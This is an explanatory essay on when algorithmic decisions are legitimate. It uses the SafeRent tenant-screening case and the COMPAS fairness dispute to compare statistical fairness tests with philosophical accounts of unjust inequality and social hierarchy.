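# Deciding Whether Algorithmic Decisions Are Legitimate: Disputes over Unjust Inequality and Evidence of Social Hierarchy

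## What it means to call an algorithmic decision legitimate

Landlords, lenders, employers, courts and public agencies use computed scores to help decide who gets a home, a loan, a job, release before trial or extra medical care. Here, an algorithmic decision is any decision about a person that rests wholly or partly on the output of a statistical model or another computed rule. Calling such a decision legitimate means that whoever makes it has a good enough justification for using that power over the person.

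Computer scientists have devised statistical tests of whether a score treats groups fairly. A score can pass such a test and critics may still call the decision illegitimate, arguing that it builds on inequalities that were already unjust. Critics and defenders of the decision often accept the same numbers but disagree about which inequalities are unjust, and about what would show that a gap between groups comes from social hierarchy.

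### One refusal, three complaints

In May 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman who worked as a security guard, learned by email that she could not rent an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, had given her a score of 324, and the building required 443, according to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024). The eleven-page report did not include an explanation of how the company calculated the score. Louis had a poor credit score and some card debt. She also had a reference from her landlord of 17 years, who confirmed that she paid on time, and a housing voucher, a federal subsidy that a public housing authority pays directly to the landlord. Shelterforce (2025) reported that nobody had asked her for proof that she could pay the rent. When she offered references, the management company's staff replied that they "do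 not accept appeals".

Louis and another tenant, Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent in 2022. No court ruled on the allegations in their amended complaint (available online from the National Consumer Law Center; NCLC, 2022) at trial, because SafeRent settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. The complaint is still useful because it combines objections that are worth considering separately.

One objection is that the score was wrong. Credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan, and the plaintiffs argued that rent is a different kind of debt. They cited a Federal Reserve survey in which, among people who expected to miss at least one bill, 45 percent expected to miss a credit card payment and only 23 percent their rent or mortgage. They added that SafeRent ignored the voucher, although housing authorities pay on average more than 73 percent of a Massachusetts voucher-holder's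 rent. The voucher argument seems much stronger. The survey suggests that people prioritize rent, but those who fall behind on cards could still miss rent more often than everyone else, which would be enough to rank applicants by their risk of missing rent.

Another objection is that scores differed between groups. In October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. The plaintiffs used these figures to draw conclusions about SafeRent's own scores, whose formula the company kept secret. Such a gap is a disparity, a measured difference between groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is just. American law allows some challenges to disparities through the doctrine of disparate impact, which holds that a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effect, without proof of intent. The U.S. Department of Justice's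 case summary, *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, records that the federal government filed a statement of interest in January 2023.

The remaining objection is that nobody should make the decision this way. Suppose SafeRent had counted the voucher, proved that its score predicted missed rent, and shown that the average score was the same for every race. Louis could still object that nobody should use a secret formula, with no appeal, to decide whether she gets a home when anyone could check her 17 years of paid rent. And someone who accepts tenant scoring could still want this score corrected.

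The settlement terms also answer different objections. SafeRent paid $2.3 million and agreed that for five years it would neither score applicants who use vouchers nor recommend for or against them, so its formula plays no part in their cases. An outside body must validate any new score, which bears on whether the score is right. The wider complaint persists. *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent*, an October 2026 guest commentary in CalMatters, concerns families whom automated rental systems leave with little recourse.

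It was also unclear who had made the decision. The management company told Louis that the screening service had turned her down, but according to the screening report, the management company had chosen the cut-off. SafeRent argued in court that it only supplied scores and that landlords decided, and the judge declined to dismiss the claims on that ground, as Fortune (2024) reported. This matters for legitimacy because a justification has to come from somebody, and here each party attributed the decision to the other.

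### Several things called legitimacy

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan define legitimacy as whether it is morally justifiable to use automated methods at all in a given setting. They put this question ahead of any comparison between groups. They give the example of facial analysis software, where making error rates equal across races would not address the fear that the police or the state will use it for oppression.

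The same chapter also uses "legitimate" in a weaker, sociological sense. People will resist institutions unless they believe those institutions are broadly in line with social values. The dispute over unjust inequality is about justification, which public belief doesn't establish, since the public may accept an indefensible scheme or revolt against a sound one.

Applying a rule consistently does not make it legitimate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who always picks a track team by the color of the runners' sneakers. The coach is consistent but has no reason for the rule. American governments often have a legal duty to give their rules a rational basis. Private companies mostly have no such duty, and in theory competitors with better rules will drive out those with bad ones. The three nonetheless hold that when the stakes are high enough, even a private decision maker owes some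 justification to the people affected. Someone who puts more weight on an owner's freedom to choose tenants will deny this, and can point out that Louis did find a landlord who did not score her, though she paid $200 a month more.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) further distinguishes mathematical from social legitimacy. It builds on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, narrow places that people must pass through to reach many goods, and treats legitimacy as the justification for how a bottleneck allocates opportunities. Mathematical legitimacy is an algorithm's accuracy on the problem its designers chose. Social legitimacy is the rationale for using that problem, with those inputs and that training objective, to ration a particular opportunity.

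SafeRent's marketing is a clear example of the mathematical kind. The company told landlords that an applicant with a score of 395 would generally do better than one with 385. Anyone with the lease records could check that claim, but checking it would not show why a prediction of "lease performance" should decide who gets an apartment, or why old card debts should count against a tenant whose rent comes mostly from public funds.

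Jain and colleagues note that an algorithm may also gain legitimacy from the process that produced it, such as a democratic procedure. This kind of legitimacy doesn't depend on accuracy, since a city council could vote openly for a scoring rule that predicts badly. A private firm could also build an accurate rule that voters never saw, in which case a landlord who defends the score as accurate and a tenant who complains that nobody authorized it may both be right. Many arguments about "legitimate" algorithms are like this, with each side using the word in a different sense.

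### Formal and substantive equality

Disagreement over social legitimacy goes back to an older disagreement about equality. Formal equality is the principle that like cases should be treated alike, which philosophers trace to Aristotle. Green (2022) explains in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that in practice this means a fair contest. The decision maker holds everyone to the same standard and considers only what they are like at the decision point, the moment when a person gets a yes or a no. The refusal of Louis appeared to meet this standard, because the management company's email referred to a single service that screened all prospective tenants.

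There are decent arguments for formal equality. A fixed rule limits officials' ability to act on whim. If the rule is public, people can also find out what it rewards and plan accordingly. And two people can agree that a landlord applied the rule evenly even if they disagree about the history of American credit.

The objection to formal equality is that a rule applied evenly preserves the inequality people bring to it. In Green's example of college admissions, if schooling is unequal by race, a college that accurately judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores will reproduce the racial gap. Catharine MacKinnon (2011), in *Substantive Equality*, goes further and argues that the formal test gets weaker as inequality gets worse. In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck down an Idaho rule that preferred men as administrators of estates. On MacKinnon's reading, the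 Court could do so because it could presume that women knew something of business. Had society kept all women illiterate, the preference for men would have looked rational and the rule would have survived, just when women needed equality most.

The same reasoning applies to scores. The wider the gap in credit histories, the more of the gap in refusals they explain, and the more reasonable the refusals look. A defender of formal equality can answer that the wrong in MacKinnon's example lies in the schooling, and that changing the estate rule is a poor way to correct it. That may be true, but MacKinnon's complaint is that a legal test examining only the rule cannot detect the wrong.

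The alternative is substantive equality, which MacKinnon credits the Supreme Court of Canada with adopting in 1989. In *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia*, the court replaced the test of likes and unlikes with one based on historical disadvantage. Later writers on algorithms borrow MacKinnon's definition of inequality, which she says is always "a social relation of rank ordering, typically on a group or categorical basis". On this view, the ranking exists before any law or decision affects it. The core of the problem is this social hierarchy, and lower pay, worse housing and everyday contempt are signs and results of it.

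On this definition, a statistical gap can be evidence of a hierarchy but is not itself one, which is why MacKinnon thinks disparate impact law captures only part of the matter. A hierarchy can also harm a single person even when no statistics show it. The groups must be real social groups, so MacKinnon excludes invented ones such as "everyone who cannot lift more than 30 lbs." By this test, Black tenants are plainly a real group, people with bad credit seem closer to an invented one, and voucher-holders are harder to place. Louis's lawyers brought claims for Black and Hispanic voucher-holders and also for voucher-holders of every race, so the lawsuit could proceed without anyone deciding whether the ranking that mattered was by race or by poverty.

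MacKinnon treats human equality as a fact, and inequality as the kind of fact that courts exist to find. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because one can be certain that no race is inferior to another and still doubt that a particular gap in credit scores comes from racial hierarchy. MacKinnon allows that the substance of inequality is "open to discussion", and thinks Canadian judges have sometimes got it wrong, for instance by making dignity the only test.

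Green distinguishes social hierarchy, meaning caste-like rankings of groups, from authority inside companies and social movements, which can help people get things done together. Substantive equality rules out the caste-like kind but permits authority as long as those at the top do not hold arbitrary or unaccountable power, and those below have standing to take part in decisions and hold those above them to account. A property manager's authority over a leasing agent is therefore not a social hierarchy in this sense. Equal moral worth also does not require people to have equal talents or, presumably, equal records of paying bills.

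### Green's two questions

Green applies the distinction to algorithms. Formal fairness depends only on how an algorithm treats people at the decision point, and is usually assessed with statistical tests. Substantive fairness also depends on the inequalities that feed into the decision and on its consequences. Green thinks the formal approach, used alone, can make an unjust practice look fair, and proposes first diagnosing the inequality, then looking for reforms that would reduce it, and only then asking whether an algorithm could help.

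The diagnosis consists of two questions. Do the disparities in the data reflect social hierarchy? And do the decision and its consequences make social hierarchy worse? Green puts these questions at the top of a flowchart that begins with a concern about discrimination in a decision. If both answers are no, the user moves on to the familiar formal tests, which Green accepts are the right tool in that case. If either answer is yes, the user stays on the substantive path, where changing the scoring procedure alone will not be enough.

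Green applies the method to pretrial detention, but it fits the rental case well enough to show what each answer requires. On the data, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that gaps in credit scores reflect a long history of Black families having less chance to build wealth. A skeptic might accept the gap but attribute it to present income or borrowing habits, and the dispute would then turn to the causes of those. On the consequences, the lawyers pointed out that a voucher-holder has an initial 120 days to find a home and can lose the voucher if the housing authority refuses an extension. A landlord's refusal can therefore lead to a tenant losing the subsidy that made her able to pay. Whether that worsens a hierarchy between groups or is a hardship for separate individuals depends partly on how many landlords use such scores and whom they turn away.

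Green writes that the two questions "lack neutral and objective answers", and that answering them means facing disputes over which inequalities are unjust and how much evidence is enough to prove a social hierarchy. Green calls this step an inflection point because the answers determine whether reform is substantive or formal. Green says defenders of formal fairness tend to answer no to both questions even about pretrial detention, where many scholars and communities plainly see racial hierarchy. In response, Green proposes giving disadvantaged communities a significant voice in answering the questions. Green also acknowledges that social justice has no single agreed definition and competes with liberty and other values.

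This concession limits what the flowchart can do. It helps people who already agree about hierarchy by keeping them from going straight to the statistics. For people who disagree about hierarchy, it mostly shows where they disagree. Two users who have the same data and agree on the arithmetic can still reach opposite answers at the first step.

In a footnote, Jain and colleagues quote Green's statement of the dispute and call the work of resolving it important and necessary. They leave that work aside, rely on their own two notions of legitimacy, and expect their argument to hold under others. This is reasonable up to a point, because their main claim is that a severe enough bottleneck calls for action even when it is legitimate. But the dispute still matters for "social legitimacy". How the wider context bears on that, they write, will depend on one's choice of worldview, and an applicant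 may well choose a different worldview from a landlord.

Calling the refusal of Mary Louis illegitimate because of unjust inequality requires a series of judgements, and reasonable people can disagree about several of them. One has to know what the statistical tests show about the score and what they leave out. One also has to explain why a gap in credit histories is unjust and not merely unfortunate, and decide whether past wrongs make it objectionable to use those histories now, even when they predict well. If the claim is that the gap comes from a ranking of groups, people have to settle how strong the evidence for that must be and who has to produce it. It also matters whether one landlord uses the score or whether it can keep a tenant out of most of the apartments in a city. Even people who agree on all of this may want different remedies: a better score, no score, or more homes that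 voucher-holders can rent. When tenants, landlords and legislators disagree, someone must still have the authority to decide.

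## What formal fairness tests measure and what they leave out

A formal fairness test compares groups at the decision point. An auditor takes the people an algorithm scored, finds out what later happened to them, and checks whether some statistic is the same in every group. For SafeRent's tenant score, the auditor would collect lease records and sort them by race. The auditor would also have to guess about applicants whom landlords turned away, such as Mary Louis, because nobody could observe whether they would have paid the rent.

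### Three tests

A is a person's group, S is the score, and Y is the outcome the score should predict, such as a new arrest. Y = 1 if the outcome happens and Y = 0 if it does not. D = 1 means the score is above the cut-off for "high risk". P is a share of people, and the vertical bar means "among those with".

Demographic parity holds if the algorithm flags the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

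Checking whether a screening company turns down equal shares of Black and white applicants requires no outcome data. The company could pass by choosing at random which applicants to turn down, as long as it turned down the same share of each group.

Sufficiency holds if people with the same score turn out to have the outcome at the same rate, whatever their group. For every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

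Many papers call this calibration. A related, simpler statistic is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. Equal PPVs mean that people labeled high-risk are equally likely to have the outcome in each group.

Separation holds if two error rates match. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people the algorithm flags among those who never have the outcome. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses among those who do:

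P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

A judge reading a score has reason to care about sufficiency, because the judge needs to know that a 7 means the same risk for every defendant. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't determine which criterion to use. "Like" could mean alike in score or alike in later conduct.

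### The COMPAS dispute

The choice between these tests became a public argument in May 2016, when the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score that many American courts use, was biased against Black defendants. The company Northpointe (now Equivant) designed the score to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS works from a series of questions and does not use race.

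ProPublica compared defendants' risk scores from Broward County, Florida, with their new arrests over two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reanalyzed the records of 6,150 of these defendants, which give false positive rates of about 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. Among defendants who were rearrested, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk label.

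Northpointe answered that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Black and white defendants labeled high-risk had roughly the same chance of reoffending, so the score had roughly equal positive predictive values (PPVs) for both groups. Other researchers also found it well calibrated. The company called the gap in error rates a natural result of unbiased scoring for groups that "happen to have different distributions of scores".

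Some critics also said that ProPublica defined "high risk" too broadly by including every score above 4 on a ten-point scale. Chouldechova found that a large racial gap remained with the cut-off at 7. Criminal history did not fully explain the gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

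ProPublica and Northpointe were each right about their own statistic. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, and this difference was enough to make both findings true.

### Why the tests conflict

The reason is a piece of arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p, meaning that a share p of them will have the outcome. The algorithm catches a share 1 − FNR of those people, which gives N × p × (1 − FNR) correct flags. By the definition of PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who will not have the outcome gives Chouldechova's identity:

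FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p/(1−p) can differ on the right side of the equation, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates.

Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50 percent and 20 percent. In both groups, the positive predictive value is 60 percent and the false negative rate is 40 percent.

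| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, will reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, will not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Missed, will reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, will not reoffend | 30 | 72 |
| PPV | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| FPR | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

A harmless person in group 1 is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a harmless person in group 2, although the label is equally reliable in both. (The low-risk label is not. Of the people without a flag, 20 in 50 reoffend in group 1 and 8 in 80 in group 2, so full sufficiency fails here, and equal PPVs alone are enough to cause the conflict.)

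Flagging 24 more harmless people in group 2 would equalize the false positive rates, but it would lower that group's PPV to 12 in 44, or 27 percent, and nobody in group 1 would be better off. More sensible adjustments also have drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept equal PPVs and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, it would miss around 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

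There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the right-hand side of the identity can be equal across groups too. If prediction is perfect, PPV is 1 and FNR is 0, so the false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They required calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. All three conditions can hold together only in the same two exceptional cases, and can approximately hold together only in situations close to one of them.

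Their proof covers any way of assigning risk, including a panel of judges working from memory. Getting rid of the algorithm would therefore leave the conflict in place and make it harder to measure.

*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) defines a condition weaker than calibration, called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets Spanning, and a score can meet both Spanning and equal error rates even in nontrivial cases. Someone who wanted full calibration would still have to explain why the weaker condition is acceptable.

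### The case against comparing error rates

An impossibility result is troubling only if both tests matter, and several writers deny that separation matters. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that fairness depends on what happens at the margin, where a decision maker is just willing to act. A court that detains everyone above one level of risk and releases everyone below it holds every defendant to the same standard. The right level depends on costs and benefits. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining a person, the court should detain those with at least a 50 percent chance of committing one.

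Error rates are averages over everyone who has the same outcome, including people whose risk is far from the cut-off, so they depend heavily on how risk is spread within a group. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. In Broward County, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offense, so using one cut-off for everyone would produce unequal error rates even if the risk estimates were excellent.

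A gap in false positive rates also doesn't mean that a score is worse at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders in one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of violent reoffending and measured how often it ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. It did so 76 percent of the time for Black defendants and 75 percent for white defendants. They then removed information about Black defendants until the false positive rates matched, which lowered the figure for Black defendants to 57 percent, where chance is 50 percent. The model now passed the test of equal false positive rates, but it was much worse for the people the test was supposed to protect.

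A later version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, adds a medical example. About 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans have diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5 percent, they screen 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. To screen 75 percent of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2 percent for Asian patients and lower it to 1 percent for white patients. Some Asian patients at real risk would then miss a test and some white patients would have an unnecessary one, with no benefit to anyone.

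This is convincing for diabetes screening. Detention is a harder case, because patients want to know if they have the disease, while defendants don't want to be jailed to keep other people safe. Corbett-Davies and Goel partly answer this by noting that most violent crime happens between people who know each other, so a defendant's own community suffers much of the harm from a mistaken release. They also allow that detention may harm some groups more than others, which could justify different cut-offs. Once such harms count, a single cut-off is fair only if somebody has weighed them correctly.

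The philosopher Brian Hedden reached a stronger conclusion in 2021 with an example about coins. Each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and happens to be sitting in one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the mark as the score and predicts heads whenever the mark is above 50 percent. Room A has ten coins marked 90 percent and ten marked 10 percent, while room B has ten marked 60 percent and ten marked 40 percent. In both rooms, half the coins are expected to land heads. But among the coins that land tails, the algorithm will on average have wrongly predicted heads for 10 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B. Despite this difference, it is hard to see how the algorithm could be unfair to either room.

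Positive predictive values also differ, at 90 percent and 60 percent. Hedden concludes that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate nearly all the statistical criteria, including equal error rates, even when base rates are equal. He thinks only calibration within groups might be necessary for fairness.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden which argues that morally distinct kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. The mark on a coin is a fact about that coin, whereas a defendant's score comes from the records of other people who share some of the defendant's traits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Grant sees an unfairness here that is absent from the coin case, because disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A poor person who would repay a loan therefore has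 trouble showing it. The coin example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but it leaves open whether they are often a sign of unfairness when the groups are races.

Calibration also has critics. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could score loan applicants by neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighborhood default at similar rates, the score is calibrated, yet the bank can use it to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in neighborhoods with high default rates. A score can also be calibrated for one pair of groups but not another. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that about 55 percent of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65 percent of men with the same score, so a 7 overstated women's risk relative to men's. The philosopher Lily Hu argued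 in 2025 that no imperfect score is calibrated for every group a person belongs to, so a score never "means the same thing" for everyone. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen adds that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring amounts to unfair bias, and doubts that algorithms should be judged differently.

Ten years after ProPublica's report, no fairness test is generally accepted. Recent defenses of comparing error rates often treat differences between groups as evidence of unfairness. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, thinks a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness without proving it. In 2025, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King took such a difference as initial evidence that a decision maker cares less about one group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this literature has "a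 hole at its very center" because scholars seldom explain what they think fairness requires before arguing about how to measure it.

### The perfect predictor

Green's objection is different because it applies even to a score with no errors. Green calls the defense of sufficiency the "fair contest" response. It holds that everyone faces one standard, the likelihood of reoffending, and that a tool is biased only if it gets somebody's likelihood wrong. Green rejects the idea in Northpointe's answer that Black and white defendants just "happen" to differ in risk. Green argues that treating risk as a neutral trait of individuals leaves out how past and present discrimination created the conditions that put Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, in addition to any bias in who gets arrested.

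A perfect risk assessment of the two groups of 100 would flag exactly the 50 people and the 20 people who will reoffend. It would produce no false positives or false negatives, so separation would hold. Everyone flagged would reoffend and nobody else would, so sufficiency would hold too. If the court detained everyone flagged, it would still detain 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. The imperfect tool in the table also flagged 50 and 20, so removing every error would change who is detained but not the gap between the groups.

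Green thinks this would punish Black communities for circumstances unjustly imposed on them, while looking fair. The example counts against the view that passing both tests makes a practice just. But the perfect tool does a lot of good compared with the imperfect one, because it releases 28 people who would have harmed nobody and detains 28 whom the imperfect tool missed. Those 28 harmless people, most of them from the disadvantaged group, have a strong interest in accuracy, whatever the history behind the base rates.

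One formal test, demographic parity, does detect the gap, because the perfect predictor fails it. But doctors who screen sensibly for diabetes fail it too, so we need other evidence to tell whether a difference such as 50 versus 20 reflects oppression or good medicine.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept more of this criticism than Northpointe did. They write that differences in reoffending are a product of past discrimination. But they think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying an existing pattern, and would have policymakers reduce the differences by other means. So the charge of treating risk as neutral applies more to Northpointe than to them. The remaining dispute is whether a court may act on a risk that is real but has an unjust cause, which depends partly on whether the unequal base rates are unjust in the first place.

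### Balancing the tests

Other researchers accept that both tests matter and look for the best balance between them. Green calls this the "formalism" response. Its supporters say that algorithms make hard choices explicit. Green quotes a 2019 paper by Kleinberg and others, which says that algorithms "let us precisely quantify tradeoffs among society's different goals". With the two groups of 100, for instance, a legislature could see how many more harmless people each possible cut-off would detain and how many crimes it would prevent, figures that no judge could provide.

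The comparison with judges deserves some weight because statistical risk tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgment, according to a large literature cited by Chouldechova. Judges may also overrule an algorithm unevenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2019 study by Alex Albright in which judges given bail recommendations based on risk scores set cash bail against the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

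Green replies that the two goods being balanced are limited, because a perfect predictor would achieve both and still leave the racial gap in place. The law may also limit the balancing, because a higher cut-off for Black defendants would often count as treating people differently by race. Green's more important reply is that researchers who weigh one error against another usually take the base rates as given and assume that a court can only release or detain. If the groups reoffended at the same rate, an imperfect tool could pass both tests, and if a high-risk label had no harmful consequences, failing them would matter much less. Green concludes that the conflict looks inescapable only because the analysis is limited to the decision point.

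The identity supports Green up to a point, because the base rate p is only an input and a government can change it. But a government can't change it in time for a judge who has to decide a case tomorrow morning using today's base rates. For that decision, knowing the trade-off is better than not knowing it. Green's criticism is strongest against people who conclude that adjusting the trade-off is the only reform available, or who don't ask whether courts should detain people for predicted crimes at all.

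### Whether the tests were meant to settle justice

The researchers who proved that the tests conflict did not claim that the tests settled much. Kleinberg and colleagues write that they make no recommendation about how to handle the conflict. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, treats statistical criteria as a way to highlight differences between groups, and the reasons for objecting to those differences as a separate matter. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of error-rate tests, conclude that algorithms encode policy choices and that people should judge them by their consequences. They and Green reject the same use of the tests for quite different reasons.

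Lawmakers and companies have been less careful in how they use formal fairness tests. A 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, knows of none that has let outsiders check whether the software predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video, one video-interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score. Even if such a tool flagged equal shares of every group, its scores could still be a bad reason to refuse anyone a job.

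Narayanan asks what people would have thought of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. The score could still be hard to understand or challenge, and courts would still be jailing people for crimes they were only predicted to commit. Like the textbook, Narayanan holds that fairness statistics are at best diagnostics that may alert someone to discrimination, and that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy.

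Formal fairness tests can give misleading results. COMPAS audits use arrests to measure reoffending, because nobody can observe every offense. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders in one group more often, an audit can mislead in either direction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that when auditors divide people by race, gender and age together, the groups can become so small that many of the violations they find are noise, while fixed thresholds miss real disparities in larger groups. Ferrara also describes how a model can favor a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so that the two biases cancel out and the model passes demographic parity while using different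 reasoning for different people.

The same error rates can also be acceptable in one program but not in another. If a high-risk label led to job training instead of jail, a high false positive rate would mean extra help for people who did not strictly need it. An auditor who saw only the scores and outcomes could not tell the two programs apart.

Members of the public also seem to consider more than the statistics when they judge fairness. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems for two unnamed races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88 percent accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78 percent accurate. Respondents rated a combined system that was 88 percent accurate for both races, one that was 83 percent accurate for both, and one that kept the original difference.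 Across the survey, people preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they were told nothing about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, people tended to rate the system that preserved the difference as fairer.

This is odd as a moral preference, since 88 percent for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Some respondents may have been rating how believable each system seemed. The researchers recruited through engineering mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups, and asked about accuracy, not base rates. In their explanation, people judged a gap by its presumed cause, and accepted it more readily if the disease seemed harder to detect in one race than if the hospital had collected poor data. The paper's abstract does not entirely fit this explanation, since it reports that respondents were especially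 willing to preserve differences that matched an imbalance in the data.

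## Rival accounts of which inequalities are unjust

Philosophers disagree about what would make unequal base rates unjust, and a hypothetical lender makes their answers easier to compare. Suppose 90 percent of borrowers in group A repay their loans, and 80 percent of borrowers in group B do. Families in group A have more wealth to pass on and live near better schools, and these advantages account for six points of the ten-point gap. Nobody knows what explains the other four. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 85 percent. The estimates are accurate for both groups, and the lender turns down a larger share of group B.

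Inherited wealth matters here because it helps people keep repaying their loans when they lose income. For example, two borrowers might earn the same wage and lose their jobs in the same week. One keeps paying because his parents can send him $3,000, while the other defaults.

### Entitlement and desert

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick held that a distribution is just if it came about in the right way. People may take unowned things if this leaves nobody else worse off, and they may sell or give away what they own. In Nozick's best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. If the fans owned their quarters and chose to spend them, Nozick thinks nobody has grounds to complain about the result. Keeping incomes equal would mean constantly interfering with what people do with their own money.

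On Nozick's libertarian view, the parents owned the $3,000 and were free to give it away, so the repayment gap is not unjust merely because inheritance explains part of it. The lender may also do as it likes with its own money, so using an accurate score and one cut-off for everybody is already more than Nozick asks. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, point out that a libertarian would also let an employer reject people because of their race. They deny that libertarianism is a kind of equal opportunity, because it doesn't equalize anything.

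One objection is that few fortunes were built without injustice. If group A's wealth comes partly from seized land, or from laws that stopped group B from buying houses, the entitlement argument fails by its own standard. Nozick recognized this and added a principle of rectification for past injustice, but he didn't work out the details. As a rough rule, he suggested that a society might have to do the best it can for whoever is worst off, because they are the most likely to have been harmed by past wrongs. He allowed that this could temporarily justify a larger state.

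A libertarian can reply that after several generations nobody can work out who would have owned what, and that taxing people who stole nothing is a new wrong. The reply has some force against claims about the distant past, but much less when the people who were refused mortgages are still alive. In any case, a libertarian who defends the gap needs to know a good deal about how it arose. (It is a further question whether the lender commits a new wrong by using data with such a history.)

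Another defense of the lender appeals to desert, the idea that people should get what their conduct has earned. In *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), Kuppler and colleagues treat lending to the applicants most likely to repay as an approximation of a desert principle. They distinguish the justice of the rule from the fairness of the prediction. If the algorithm underestimates women's chances of repaying, rejecting a woman's application can be just, because the rule is just, and still be unfair.

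Many people find desert compelling when they think about debt. Somebody who went without holidays to pay off a card has earned a trust that somebody who ignored the bills has not. But desert applies to only part of the gap. A borrower did nothing to earn the $3,000 from their parents, and even the unexplained four points may have little to do with conduct. People also deserve things for what they have done, while a score estimates what they will do. An applicant refused because people with similar schooling often default has not yet done anything wrong. Desert therefore supports using a person's own payment record much better than using traits they share with other people.

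Defenders of merit often hold a less demanding view, that the best-qualified applicant should win regardless of how they became qualified. Khan and colleagues think this improves on hereditary privilege. But like formal equality in general, it preserves the advantages people bring to the contest, and it can widen the gap between them afterwards. In their example, an algorithm gives a borrower with bad credit a loan at 5 million percent interest. The borrower defaults because of the terms, and the default makes the next loan even more expensive.

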